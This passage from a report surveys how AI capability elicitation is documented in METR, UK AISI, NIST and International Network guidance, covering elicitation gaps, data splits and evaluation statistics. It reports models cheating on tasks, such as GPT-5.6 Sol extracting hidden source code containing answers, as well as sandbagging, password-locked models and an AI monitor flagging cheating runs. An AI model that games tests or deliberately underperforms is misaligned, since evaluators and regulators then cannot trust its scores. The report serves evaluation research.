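# How much of the skill of eliciting AI capabilities is written down in published guidelines

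## What is capability elicitation, and what would it mean to write it down?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator rewrites the instructions, gives the model software tools, lets it attempt a task many times, or trains it a little further on that kind of task, and checks whether the results improve. This matters because a model can fail a task under one set-up and pass it under another, and AI companies and governments rely on test scores when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

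Several organisations have published guidance on how to do this, but it is still unclear how much of the skill these documents contain. This matters in practice to an outside team (evaluators who do not work for the developer of the model under test), because it may have little else to go on.

Definitions of elicitation differ slightly. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses the term for experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, defines it almost the same way but adds that evaluators want the level of ability that bears on their question, which need not be the upper limit. A bank choosing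 a customer-service model wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, while someone asking whether a model could help build a weapon wants to know how it performs for a user who is trying hard, so the relevant level is the upper limit.

### Why a score depends on the test

A test score depends on both the model and how the evaluator set up the test, including the wording of the task, the tools, the time allowed and the marking method. Suppose the task is to find and repair a fault in a large program. A model that must answer in one reply, without running any code, has to guess. With a command line, the same model can run the program, read the error and try again, so its score may be very different. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

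The main techniques fall into six families:

- Prompting changes the words the model receives. Example: the evaluator tells the model to break a chemistry problem into steps before answering.
- Tools let the model do things other than write text. Example: a Python interpreter, so that it can run a calculation.
- A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Example: a program that returns each error message to the model and asks for another attempt.
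- Repeated sampling collects many answers to one task. Example: the model writes twenty solutions and the evaluator keeps the one that passes an automatic check.
- A larger reasoning budget lets the model do more working before it answers. Example: the evaluator moves the "reasoning effort" setting from low to high.
- Fine-tuning is further training. Example: the evaluator trains the model on a few hundred solved tasks that resemble those in the test.

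Each of these also raises a question about what the score means. Repeated sampling is the clearest example. If a model solves a task on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Either 10% or 65% could be the right figure to report, depending on how the model will be used. Someone who can easily check answers can discard the failures, but someone who needs dozens of steps in a row to go right has no use for a one-in-ten success rate. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explained that its example protocol used average success partly because its tasks were mostly routine ones that an autonomous system would have to perform reliably.

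Of the elicitation methods, fine-tuning changes the model most. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to reveal a capability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the capability without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few solved examples worked reasonably well, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, was ineffective. These were artificial cases, and a model that underperforms for ordinary reasons may respond differently. Fine-tuning also requires more access to the model than prompting does. METR thought it could probably have improved its agents significantly further with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

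Refusals can lower a score too. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Many developers therefore keep a version with reduced safety restrictions, called a low-refusal model, for testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that ordinary safety training masks capabilities that even poorly resourced people could reach with basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the restrictions).

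### What a low score can support

Under-elicitation is testing a model so weakly that its score understates what others could get from it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would produce. Both matter most when someone offers a low score as evidence of safety.

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 35%. Let *m* be the measured score, *g* the elicitation gap and *T* the threshold. The developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if *m* + *g* < *T*, which here means the gap must be under 15 percentage points. If the model had instead completed 60% of the tasks without cheating, it would be over the threshold regardless of the gap.

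Arguments of this form are common. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", in which experts identify a skill that attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and developers treat a model's failure at that skill as evidence that the risk is low enough even without safeguards. In the numerical version in METR's protocol, a model's score is the length of a task, measured in human working time. METR judged in 2024 that a score under one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%) unlikely.

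*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, sets out the steps in this reasoning. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that stands in for it, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the real risk. Elicitation has to supply an upper bound, and the essay distinguishes two things it might bound. The first is what a human adversary could get out of the model, which the evaluator can assess by checking whether the testers are more numerous and more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. That comparison does not settle the second, which is what the model itself might do in use that it did not do in the test, perhaps because it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

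Nobody can tell the size of the gap from the test that produced it, because measuring it takes better elicitation, which the evaluators would have used if they had it. The gap also grows after the test. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with tools that appear later. METR (2024) accordingly suggested adding a safety margin to the measured score, to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who steal the model. The margin is an estimate of *g*, and the safety argument depends on how accurate that estimate is.

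Errors also occur in the other direction. A spurious failure is one that evaluators judge to come from the test set-up or an easily fixed flaw rather than a lack of capability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents (2026)* gives a clear example, in which a scoring fault in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, led to a 16% underestimate of the performance of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Other cases are harder to judge. The same paper reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of those errors will come from badly built tools, and others from the model's inability to use good ones. METR points out that evaluators who excuse too many failures as spurious will overestimate the model. The Frontier Model Forum adds a middle category for limitations that particular adversaries could overcome in some circumstances but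 not consistently.

### Hygiene, technique and the judgment of enough

A guideline on elicitation can try to put three different kinds of knowledge on paper.

Experimental hygiene keeps the measurement reliable whatever techniques the team uses. Its central rule is that evaluators improve their prompts and scaffolds on a development set of tasks and take the reported score from a separate test set, which they don't use until the end. Without that separation, a team can tune its prompts to the particular questions, and the score will then overstate how well the model does on new ones. The International Network calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Hygiene also includes repeating runs, recording settings and reading transcripts of failures. Most of these practices come from ordinary experimental science and carry over from one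 model to the next, so they are comparatively easy to write down.

Technique, which the six families above cover, includes the choice of prompt, tools and scaffold, and it is harder to write down. A prompt that helps one model may do nothing for its successor. UK AISI calls elicitation part craft and finds that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks. A document can list techniques without conveying how to choose among them or how to notice that one has gone wrong. Some of the knowledge may also be unsuitable for publication. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)*, an agenda for international research, cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

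Then someone has to judge whether the team has done enough. METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The Frontier Model Forum bases the answer on what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources. Evaluators can use either criterion to guide their thinking, but they still have to decide for themselves. The low-score argument depends on this judgment more than on anything else, because a team that tests carefully but uses mediocre prompts will produce a precise, reproducible underestimate.

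In daily work, evaluators use all three together. When a run fails, they read the transcript as a matter of hygiene, use judgment to decide whether the failure was spurious, and use technique to fix it if it was.

### Specified, named, absent

This report uses three grades to compare how fully each document describes a practice. A practice is *specified* if the document gives a rule that two teams would apply in the same way, *named* if the document mentions it but leaves its application to judgment, and *absent* if the document does not mention it.

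The same instruction can be written in three versions. The first is "use good prompts", which no team could be caught breaking, because every team believes its prompts are good.

The second is "iterate on prompts using held-out data", meaning a development set kept separate from the test set. A reviewer with the logs could check whether anyone tuned a prompt on the test tasks. But the instruction doesn't cover what to change in a prompt or when to stop changing it.

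The third version is a full recipe, invented here for illustration:

> Divide the tasks at random, three quarters for development and one quarter for the test. Try the twelve prompt templates in the appendix. Then spend up to 80 staff hours and $20,000 of computing revising the best one. Stop early if five revisions in a row fail to raise the development score by one percentage point. Run the final prompt five times on every test task and report the mean.

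| Version | Separate data (hygiene) | Choice of prompts (technique) | When to stop (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use good prompts" | Absent | Named | Absent |
| "Iterate on prompts using held-out data" | Specified | Named | Absent |
| Full recipe | Specified | Specified for the templates, named for the revisions | Specified |

The grades apply to practices, so a single sentence can receive more than one. They don't measure whether the advice is good. "Always set the temperature to zero" (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output) would be perfectly specified, but in METR's experience that setting seemed to reduce performance. Two teams could follow even the full recipe to the letter and report different scores because one had better ideas for revisions. The recipe's stopping rule takes effect both when the model can't do any better and when the team has run out of good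 ideas. METR likewise concedes that after a month of effort, a developer's own staff may not have tried some easy trick that works.

Some real guidance falls on the boundary between categories. The International Network suggests putting 70–80% of the tasks in the development set and 20–30% in the test set, but adds in a footnote that these are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. It therefore specifies that the sets should be separate but gives their sizes only as a starting point. A clearer case of "named" appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review of the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. The review credits one developer's framework for listing fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups, prompt optimisation and tools, but observes that it could have added specifics such as the amount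 of computing for fine-tuning. A second team reading that framework would know what to attempt but not how much of it the developer had done.

### Who publishes the guidance

METR wrote its protocol for AI developers and evaluators, and hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the elicitation within a month. UK AISI wrote its protocol to standardise work among its own researchers, then published it. The International Network addresses third-party evaluators, especially those new to the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. It released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. In November it followed with a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where uplift means the help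 that a system gives people with a task. The Frontier Model Forum describes practice among its member companies, and individual developers publish safety frameworks and test reports to tell regulators and the public what they did.

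## What do METR's documents tell an evaluator to do?

METR published its guidance in March 2024 as a package containing a suite of tasks, software for running them, guidelines for capability elicitation, an example evaluation protocol, and an overview page listing each part's strengths and limits. In the overview, METR labels the package version 0.1 and warns that it expects many bugs and mistakes. This section draws on the overview, the protocol and METR's evaluation reports. METR's detailed elicitation criteria are in the separate guidelines, so grades of "named" or "absent" here apply only to the overview and the protocol.

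The protocol covers only the danger from AI systems that could carry out harmful projects from start to finish without people doing the difficult parts. This includes cases where someone steals a model's weights and then prompts or fine-tunes the model to do damage, so the evaluator has to consider what a capable thief could add to the model.

### The four steps

METR sets out this procedure:

1. Elicit the model's abilities on the development tasks.
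2. Run the model on the test tasks, within a computing budget and for a suitable number of runs.
3. Score each run.
4. Combine the scores into a single number.

METR tells the team to elicit capabilities by working on fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding until the model does better on the development tasks. The public part of METR's task suite can form the core of the development set, and the private part the core of the test set. METR expects the team to write more tasks of its own, partly for statistical power and partly to have a third, "train" set to practise on. The protocol has little else on technique. It contains no prompts, doesn't specify how much training data to use, and has no rule for when to give up on one scaffold and try another.

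The rules for running the test are much more definite. The computing budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If an expert would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600 of computing. METR reasons that a model that costs more than this is not economically competitive with people, and that the agents of 2024 rarely made good use of larger budgets. It concedes that success at a higher price could still be worrying.

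METR had seen large differences between repeated runs of an identical agent on the same task, so it included a rule about repeating runs. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores four hours or more, and wants to be 95% confident that a new model is below that. The team runs every task once and gets a 95% confidence interval of two to five hours. Because the interval includes the threshold, the team must either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below four hours or treat the model as over the threshold. Repeating a test until it gives the desired result will sometimes produce that result by chance, so METR also asks for a statistical correction for early stopping. METR doesn't say which correction to use, but the rule counts as specified because two teams following it would otherwise act in the same way.

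To combine the scores, METR sorts the tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and each level above it holds tasks about four times as long, up to level 6, where they take 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get *L*, and converts the sum into a time horizon in hours:

*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

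In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. These rates add up to an *L* of about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. Adding 0.5 to *L* doubles the horizon. If a badly designed tool had caused every failure at level 3, repairing it would add that 0.5 and raise the same model's horizon to 3.4 hours.

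METR also requires evaluators to check the result. They must read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and work out why the agent failed, to make sure that the cause was not the task, the scoring, the infrastructure or the scaffold. They must also look at the pattern of successes. METR describes a hypothetical model that completes only 70% of tasks lasting several minutes but 20% of tasks lasting a month, and advises evaluators to assume that its overall score is misleading.

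Two teams following these instructions would read the same transcripts but might disagree about why a command failed, because the protocol has no procedure for telling whether the tool or the model caused the failure.

### Could another team do better?

By METR's standard, a team has done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" raise the model's score on the test tasks. Evaluators therefore have to try what competent people in the field already know how to do, but they don't have to find a trick that nobody could have foreseen or carry out a long research programme. A team that tested a model's programming without letting it run any code would clearly fail to meet the standard.

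Most cases are less obvious, and METR doesn't describe the other team. It could be two engineers with ordinary access to the model, or twenty with the weights. METR also doesn't say whether "rapidly" means a day or a month, or whether a gain of two percentage points would count. An evaluator could settle these points and hire a second team to try, but the protocol doesn't require it. In practice, the first team has to imagine a rival and predict how well it would do, and that depends on what the first team knows about elicitation. A team that has never heard of a technique won't imagine a rival using it. The test therefore sets a standard without giving a method, because a team needs elicitation skill to judge whether its own elicitation was good enough.

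If a developer's own staff can't elicit much greater capabilities in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But general progress in building agents could later make a difficult improvement easy.

A month of failed attempts is only informative if the attempts were good ones, and METR recognised that someone would have to check. Models in 2024 typically came trained as helpful assistants and did badly on long autonomous tasks by default. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by not trying very hard, without ever seeing the test tasks. METR suggested three ways to guard against this:

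- Outside evaluators do all of the elicitation.
- Outside evaluators go through the developer's report and look for warning signs.
- The developer states publicly that it did its best, and whistleblowers speak up if that is misleading.

Each of these relies on somebody's opinion of the effort. METR wanted a protocol that people could specify in advance and that depended as little as possible on a small group's judgment. The rules on budgets and repeated runs come much closer to this than the sufficiency test does.

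In the overview, METR says its approach makes a team less likely to miss important capabilities, because the team corrects easily fixed failures "at test time". But a team that repairs its scaffold after seeing the model fail on test tasks is adapting to those tasks, which separating development tasks from test tasks is supposed to prevent. Neither the overview nor the protocol explains how far such repairs may go.

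### The time and experience it takes

METR allowed about a month and up to $2 million for each evaluation. A developer that ran ten evaluations a year would spend up to $20 million, and METR thought that spending much more might become a significant expense for the smallest leading companies.

The one-month estimate assumes an experienced team. METR gives no figure for a team starting from nothing, though such a team needs written guidance most. It also warns that finding and correcting the model's failures can take a lot of staff time.

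This work doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Evaluators can misclassify failures in either direction, and METR adds that some easily fixed limitations may never show up as specific failures. Reading transcripts can reveal a broken tool, but it is much less likely to reveal that a missing technique would have made the model reason better throughout, because the resulting errors look like ordinary mistakes.

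### The o1 evaluation

In late 2024 METR tested an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on that scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for example by having the model choose among six options at each step. After that, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

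METR still didn't consider the result a good upper bound. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed after adapting the scaffold were likely spurious. Some were failures to use the tools correctly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The elicitation clearly fails the test of sufficiency, since quick early gains and many apparently fixable failures both suggest that another team could do better. That September, METR had similarly reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini.

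The 70% figure doesn't show how much better another team could do. In an online discussion of the result, a member of METR's evaluation team said that the category of spurious failures was rather broad and included many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't solve. The same person estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, about half of the failures METR classed as spurious could be fixed with a small amount of effort.

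Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs, and 70% of its 50 failures, or 35, are spurious. An evaluator who counts only the observed successes reports 50%. One who assumes that half of the spurious failures would become successes after a little work reports about 67%, and one who counts all of them as successes reports 85%. The middle figure, though it looks the most reasonable, applies one person's estimate about earlier models to a new one. It also assumes that the model would finish the task once somebody removed the first obstacle, but the model might fail later for a different reason.

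### How METR's practice has changed

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports as of September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. Four of the reports show how METR's approach to elicitation has developed.

| Models and date of report | Time spent on elicitation | Token limit per attempt | Help from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
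| DeepSeek-V3, February 2025 | Less than for other models | 2 million | None |
| Six DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 | About one workday per model | 2 million or 8 million | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Not stated (the whole evaluation took two weeks) | 32 million | Written assurances, access to the model's reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Scaffold set-up guide, "railfree" version of the model, access to its reasoning, answers to a questionnaire |

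The meaning of elicitation has narrowed. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) uses the word to mean modifying the scaffold and leaves out fine-tuning, which the protocol lists first among its techniques. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so METR had the access it needed to fine-tune the model. METR thought that basic further training could significantly improve the model as an agent, but it also speculated that more elicitation, including fine-tuning, wouldn't significantly change its results, and it tested neither idea.

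METR did keep its development and test tasks separate in this evaluation. While working on the development tasks, it found that its basic scaffold, which had worked well for most leading models, was not enough for DeepSeek-V3, and that a more complicated one, Triframe, improved performance significantly. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan and propose six commands, three based on the plan and three that don't use it. The model then rates each command twice, and Triframe runs the one with the best average. METR directs readers to the code, which is far more exact than anything in the protocol. Another team could run Triframe without any skill in designing scaffolds, but would still have to notice when a model needed a different scaffold.

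METR had no separate development set for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and deliberately did less elicitation on it. It had already found that its general development tasks were a poor guide to performance on AI research. Because METR kept development and test data separate, the team had no suitable tasks to practise on and couldn't do much to improve the agent.

METR has sometimes spent far less than a month on elicitation. In its June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, it described its roughly one workday of elicitation per model as limited and acknowledged that other scaffolds might work much better. It also ran two of the models at temperature zero, which it had advised against in 2024, without giving a reason.

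Budgets also work differently in these reports. Each is a fixed limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and METR checks whether a higher limit would help. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had 32 million tokens for each attempt, and METR found that its score rose only modestly after the first 5 million. This check seems a better guide than the 2024 rule about labour costs, because it uses evidence from the model under test. But a score that stops rising with one scaffold might continue to rise with another.

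METR also tested the same model with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The estimated time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, although the two did not run on exactly the same tasks. The horizon in these reports is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time, so it is not directly comparable with a score from the 2024 formula. METR staff also read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks as faulty. Leaving those tasks out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because staff looked only at failures, so they would have missed a fault that made a task too easy.

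More importantly, METR now asks the developer whether its evaluation has missed anything. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. The "other team" in the test of sufficiency is now a real team at the developer, with full access to the model, and METR can ask it directly.

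The answer's reliability depends on the developer's own efforts and candour. METR did not verify the assurances and assumed that they were true. "Drastically" also leaves as much room for judgment as "rapidly" did. METR had little time to find improvements itself. Eight days into the evaluation, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report with the company two days later.

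By 2026, successful runs had become as hard to interpret as failed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if evaluators discard those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

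The 2024 rule on reading transcripts doesn't deal with this problem, because it covers only runs that scored below the maximum. METR had already gone beyond the rule with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it used an AI monitor to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 of them after reading the transcripts. METR also believes that the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If a new prompt raises the score, evaluators therefore have to find out whether the model is working better or cheating more.

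For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold. So some of the knowledge METR lacked when it tested o1 may now be written down, but METR doesn't describe the guide's contents in its summary.

METR has since put less weight on testing a single model at release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and calls periodic assessments of whole companies a much more promising way to judge the risk that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. The evaluators still used benchmarks and set the models open-ended challenges. They also collected information on how the companies used AI agents internally, which is evidence of what the models can do for people with strong reasons to get the most out of them.

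## What do government institutes tell evaluators to do?

METR wrote its protocol for one kind of danger. Government institutes test models for several, including hacking, autonomous action and criminal misuse, and they need results that different teams can compare, so they have more reason to standardise elicitation. They began publishing advice only recently. In October 2024, UK AISI set out its thinking on third-party evaluations to start a conversation, not to give robust recommendations. It published its elicitation protocol in July 2025. NIST released draft practices for benchmark tests in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for outside evaluators, in July 2026.

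This advice is most specific about how to keep the results of an elicitation experiment trustworthy, and much less specific about how to make a model perform better.

### The UK protocol

The UK protocol is a checklist intended to promote scientific rigour, internal knowledge sharing and "elicitation craftsmanship". A team at UK AISI spent two months standardising elicitation across the institute's research groups.

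To make an experiment rigorous, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, which happens when information about the test tasks reaches the people or software tuning the set-up. They need the baseline because an elicitation experiment measures a change. If a model with a Python interpreter solves 55% of a set of problems, the team can't tell how much the interpreter contributed until it has run the model on the same problems without one.

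To share knowledge, UK AISI's researchers report results in a common format, including failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. These records may be the closest thing to written elicitation skill, since they show what helped on which model and what made no difference. But UK AISI keeps them for its own staff, so outside teams that adopt the practice have to fill their records from their own experiments.

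The craftsmanship part covers the design of prompts and scaffolds. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance, including chain-of-thought reasoning (having the model work through a problem in steps). Because the number of possible prompts is unlimited, a team could only exhaust a set list of techniques, and UK AISI's summary of the checklist doesn't include one. The checklist itself is more detailed and may give fuller rules for techniques that the summary only names.

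UK AISI doesn't expect the checklist to cover everything. It treats the more intuitive and creative elements of elicitation as "evolving norms", which its researchers shape through practice and a dedicated working group coordinates. This is reasonable for advice that may be out of date when the next model arrives. But it also means that researchers at the institute share some of the skill by talking to each other, and outside teams can't learn that part from the checklist.

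UK AISI also suggests using elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker, who vary in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. An evaluator could test a model first with prompts an amateur might write, then with a multi-agent scaffold that only a well-funded group could run. Elicitation would be enough once it matched what the attacker the team was worried about could do. However, UK AISI's summary doesn't describe any particular attacker, so two teams could still disagree about what an amateur can do.

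The posts listed on UK AISI's website through late October 2026 include no newer elicitation protocol, but the institute has released software. One tool, optstop, keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a written stopping rule for measurement. A team can use it to check that a score of 40% is precise, but not to find out whether a better prompt would have produced 60%.

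### NIST's draft practices

NIST's draft, NIST AI 800-2, comes from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes CAISI as the federal government's main point of contact with industry for testing frontier models. CAISI based the draft on its work with American AI companies and on measurement research. The draft is meant for technical staff and for people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement officials. Its practices are voluntary, and CAISI asked commenters which were already established and which were still emerging.

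The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from an organisation that wants independent certification of AI agents' behaviour, counts nine practices in the NIST document. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST calls elicitation "performance optimization". According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists it as one of four principles for designing a test, alongside comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use) and cost control. Each of the other three can conflict with it. Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same prompt, and A scores 60% and B 50%. The evaluator then rewrites the prompt to suit B, which now scores 65%. The new score is better evidence of what B can do, but it can't be fairly compared with A's unless A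 gets a similar amount of work. The rewritten prompt may also be unlike anything an ordinary customer would type, and the rewriting costs money. An evaluator looking for an upper limit has to put performance ahead of the other principles.

The draft does cover AI agents. The Box Commons praises it for treating the scaffold as one of the test's settings, discussing limits on tokens, time and cost, and including stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. Smith reports that CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model with access may look up the answers.

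Commenters on the draft found gaps that bear on elicitation. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They found that an agent could fail a task, or act differently, when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. If an evaluator tries only one wording, a low score may therefore reflect the wording rather than the model's ability. Princeton University thought the draft understated this problem and should have made repeated runs a basic requirement, instead of presenting them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Box Commons complained that the draft doesn't advise evaluators on when to repeat an evaluation. This omission is serious for tests of dangerous capabilities because the elicitation gap grows over time.

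The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The International Network still cited the initial public draft in July, and no final version appears to have come out since.

### What the International Network covers

The International Network's document covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It is written for evaluators who use tests that others have built.

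The document excludes several kinds of work:

- Agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks.
- Expert assessments, which need specialists to judge whether a model performs at a professional level.
- Red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave.
- Human uplift studies, the subject of NIST's draft of November 2026.
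- Open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field.

These exclusions leave out much of elicitation. Two of the six families of technique, tools and scaffolds, belong mainly to agentic evaluations, and the document doesn't discuss a third, fine-tuning. That leaves prompting, repeated sampling and reasoning budgets. For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's protocol and two academic papers, but METR's protocol has little guidance on how to design a scaffold.

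The document also gives little guidance on refusals. The Network tells evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and describe any jailbreaks they tried and the effects. It concedes in a footnote that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, and suggests checking the logs for them.

The Network's guidance covers a narrower subject but handles the conflict between fairness and elicitation well. Evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also give the models the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. The Network observes that a prompt poorly suited to a model shows little about what the model could do with a good one.

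### Splitting 200 questions

The Network's most detailed advice concerns data. Where possible, evaluators should divide their test items into three sets:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which produces the reported score once tuning is over.

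This guidance adds a small exploratory set to the usual development and test sets, and no item may appear in more than one of the three. A team can read answers to the exploratory items closely and guess at what is going wrong without using up data it will need later.

Suppose a team has 200 questions and assigns 4 to exploration, 150 to tuning and 46 to evaluation. After tuning, the model answers 23 of the 46 correctly, a score of 50%. The 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* on *n* questions is approximately

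1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which here comes to 14 percentage points. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If the team had used all 200 questions for the final score, the margin would have been 7 points, but it would have had nothing left to tune on.

A margin this wide can undermine a safety argument. The developer in the first section had a threshold of 50% for extra safeguards, and its model scored about 35%. If the test had 46 questions and the model answered 16 correctly, its score would be 35%, but the plausible range due to chance would reach 48.5%. That leaves less than two points below the threshold to allow for the elicitation gap.

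The team could move questions from tuning to evaluation, but that would make it harder to tell which prompt is better. Suppose two prompts lead to different results on one question in five. The table shows how far apart their scores must be for the team to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

| Exploration / tuning / evaluation | Margin on a final score near 50% | Smallest convincing difference between two prompts |
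|---|---|---|
| 4 / 150 / 46 | 14 points | 7 points |
| 4 / 98 / 98 | 10 points | 9 points |
| 4 / 46 / 150 | 8 points | 13 points |

On these assumptions, the even split looks better than the recommended one. The team loses about two points of sensitivity when comparing prompts, but the final margin shrinks by more than four points. A team that uses software to generate and compare hundreds of prompts might still prefer the larger tuning set, since it will be looking for small improvements.

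The Network itself cautions that absolute numbers usually matter more than its percentages, which supports the same conclusion. With 2,000 questions, putting 75% into tuning would be wasteful. A team could tune on 300 and keep almost 1,700 for evaluation, which would bring the margin of error down to about 2.4 points.

However a team divides its questions, it gains a lot from keeping the evaluation set separate. Suppose it tries twelve equally good prompts, and any two of them give different results on a fifth of the questions. On 150 tuning questions, the highest-scoring prompt will score about four points above its true level on average. A team that reported that score would mistake luck for successful elicitation. Running the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the bias.

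Repeating each question reduces the margin of error only in some cases. If the model has an even chance on every question, five attempts at each reduce the 14-point margin to about 6. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the others, repetition doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the set. The Network recommends several trials per item and a power analysis (a calculation of how many items a test needs), but it leaves the numbers to the evaluator. Better statistical methods may also extract more information from the same data. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST used generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions, to analyse the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this method quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

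### Keeping records and choosing settings

The International Network asks evaluators to record each change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it, and how it affected the results. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded. Two teams could follow this rule in much the same way, and outsiders can use the records to help judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

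Two teams could both report 52% after very different amounts of progress towards a plateau. In the first team's log, the score rises from 40% to 52% over six revisions and then stays there for another ten. The second team's score was still rising when its money ran out, so that team probably left a larger elicitation gap. The Network says that documentation lets others assess whether the final set-up was a "fair" test, but doesn't tell evaluators to look for a plateau or give any other rule for when to stop tuning.

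Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that a team documents, reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft report before it starts work on the model. An elicitation team can't write all its prompts in advance, because good revisions respond to the model's mistakes. But it could fix its budget and stopping rule, which would prevent it from stopping early once it got the low score it wanted.

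The Network also goes through the inference settings, which control how a model produces its answers:

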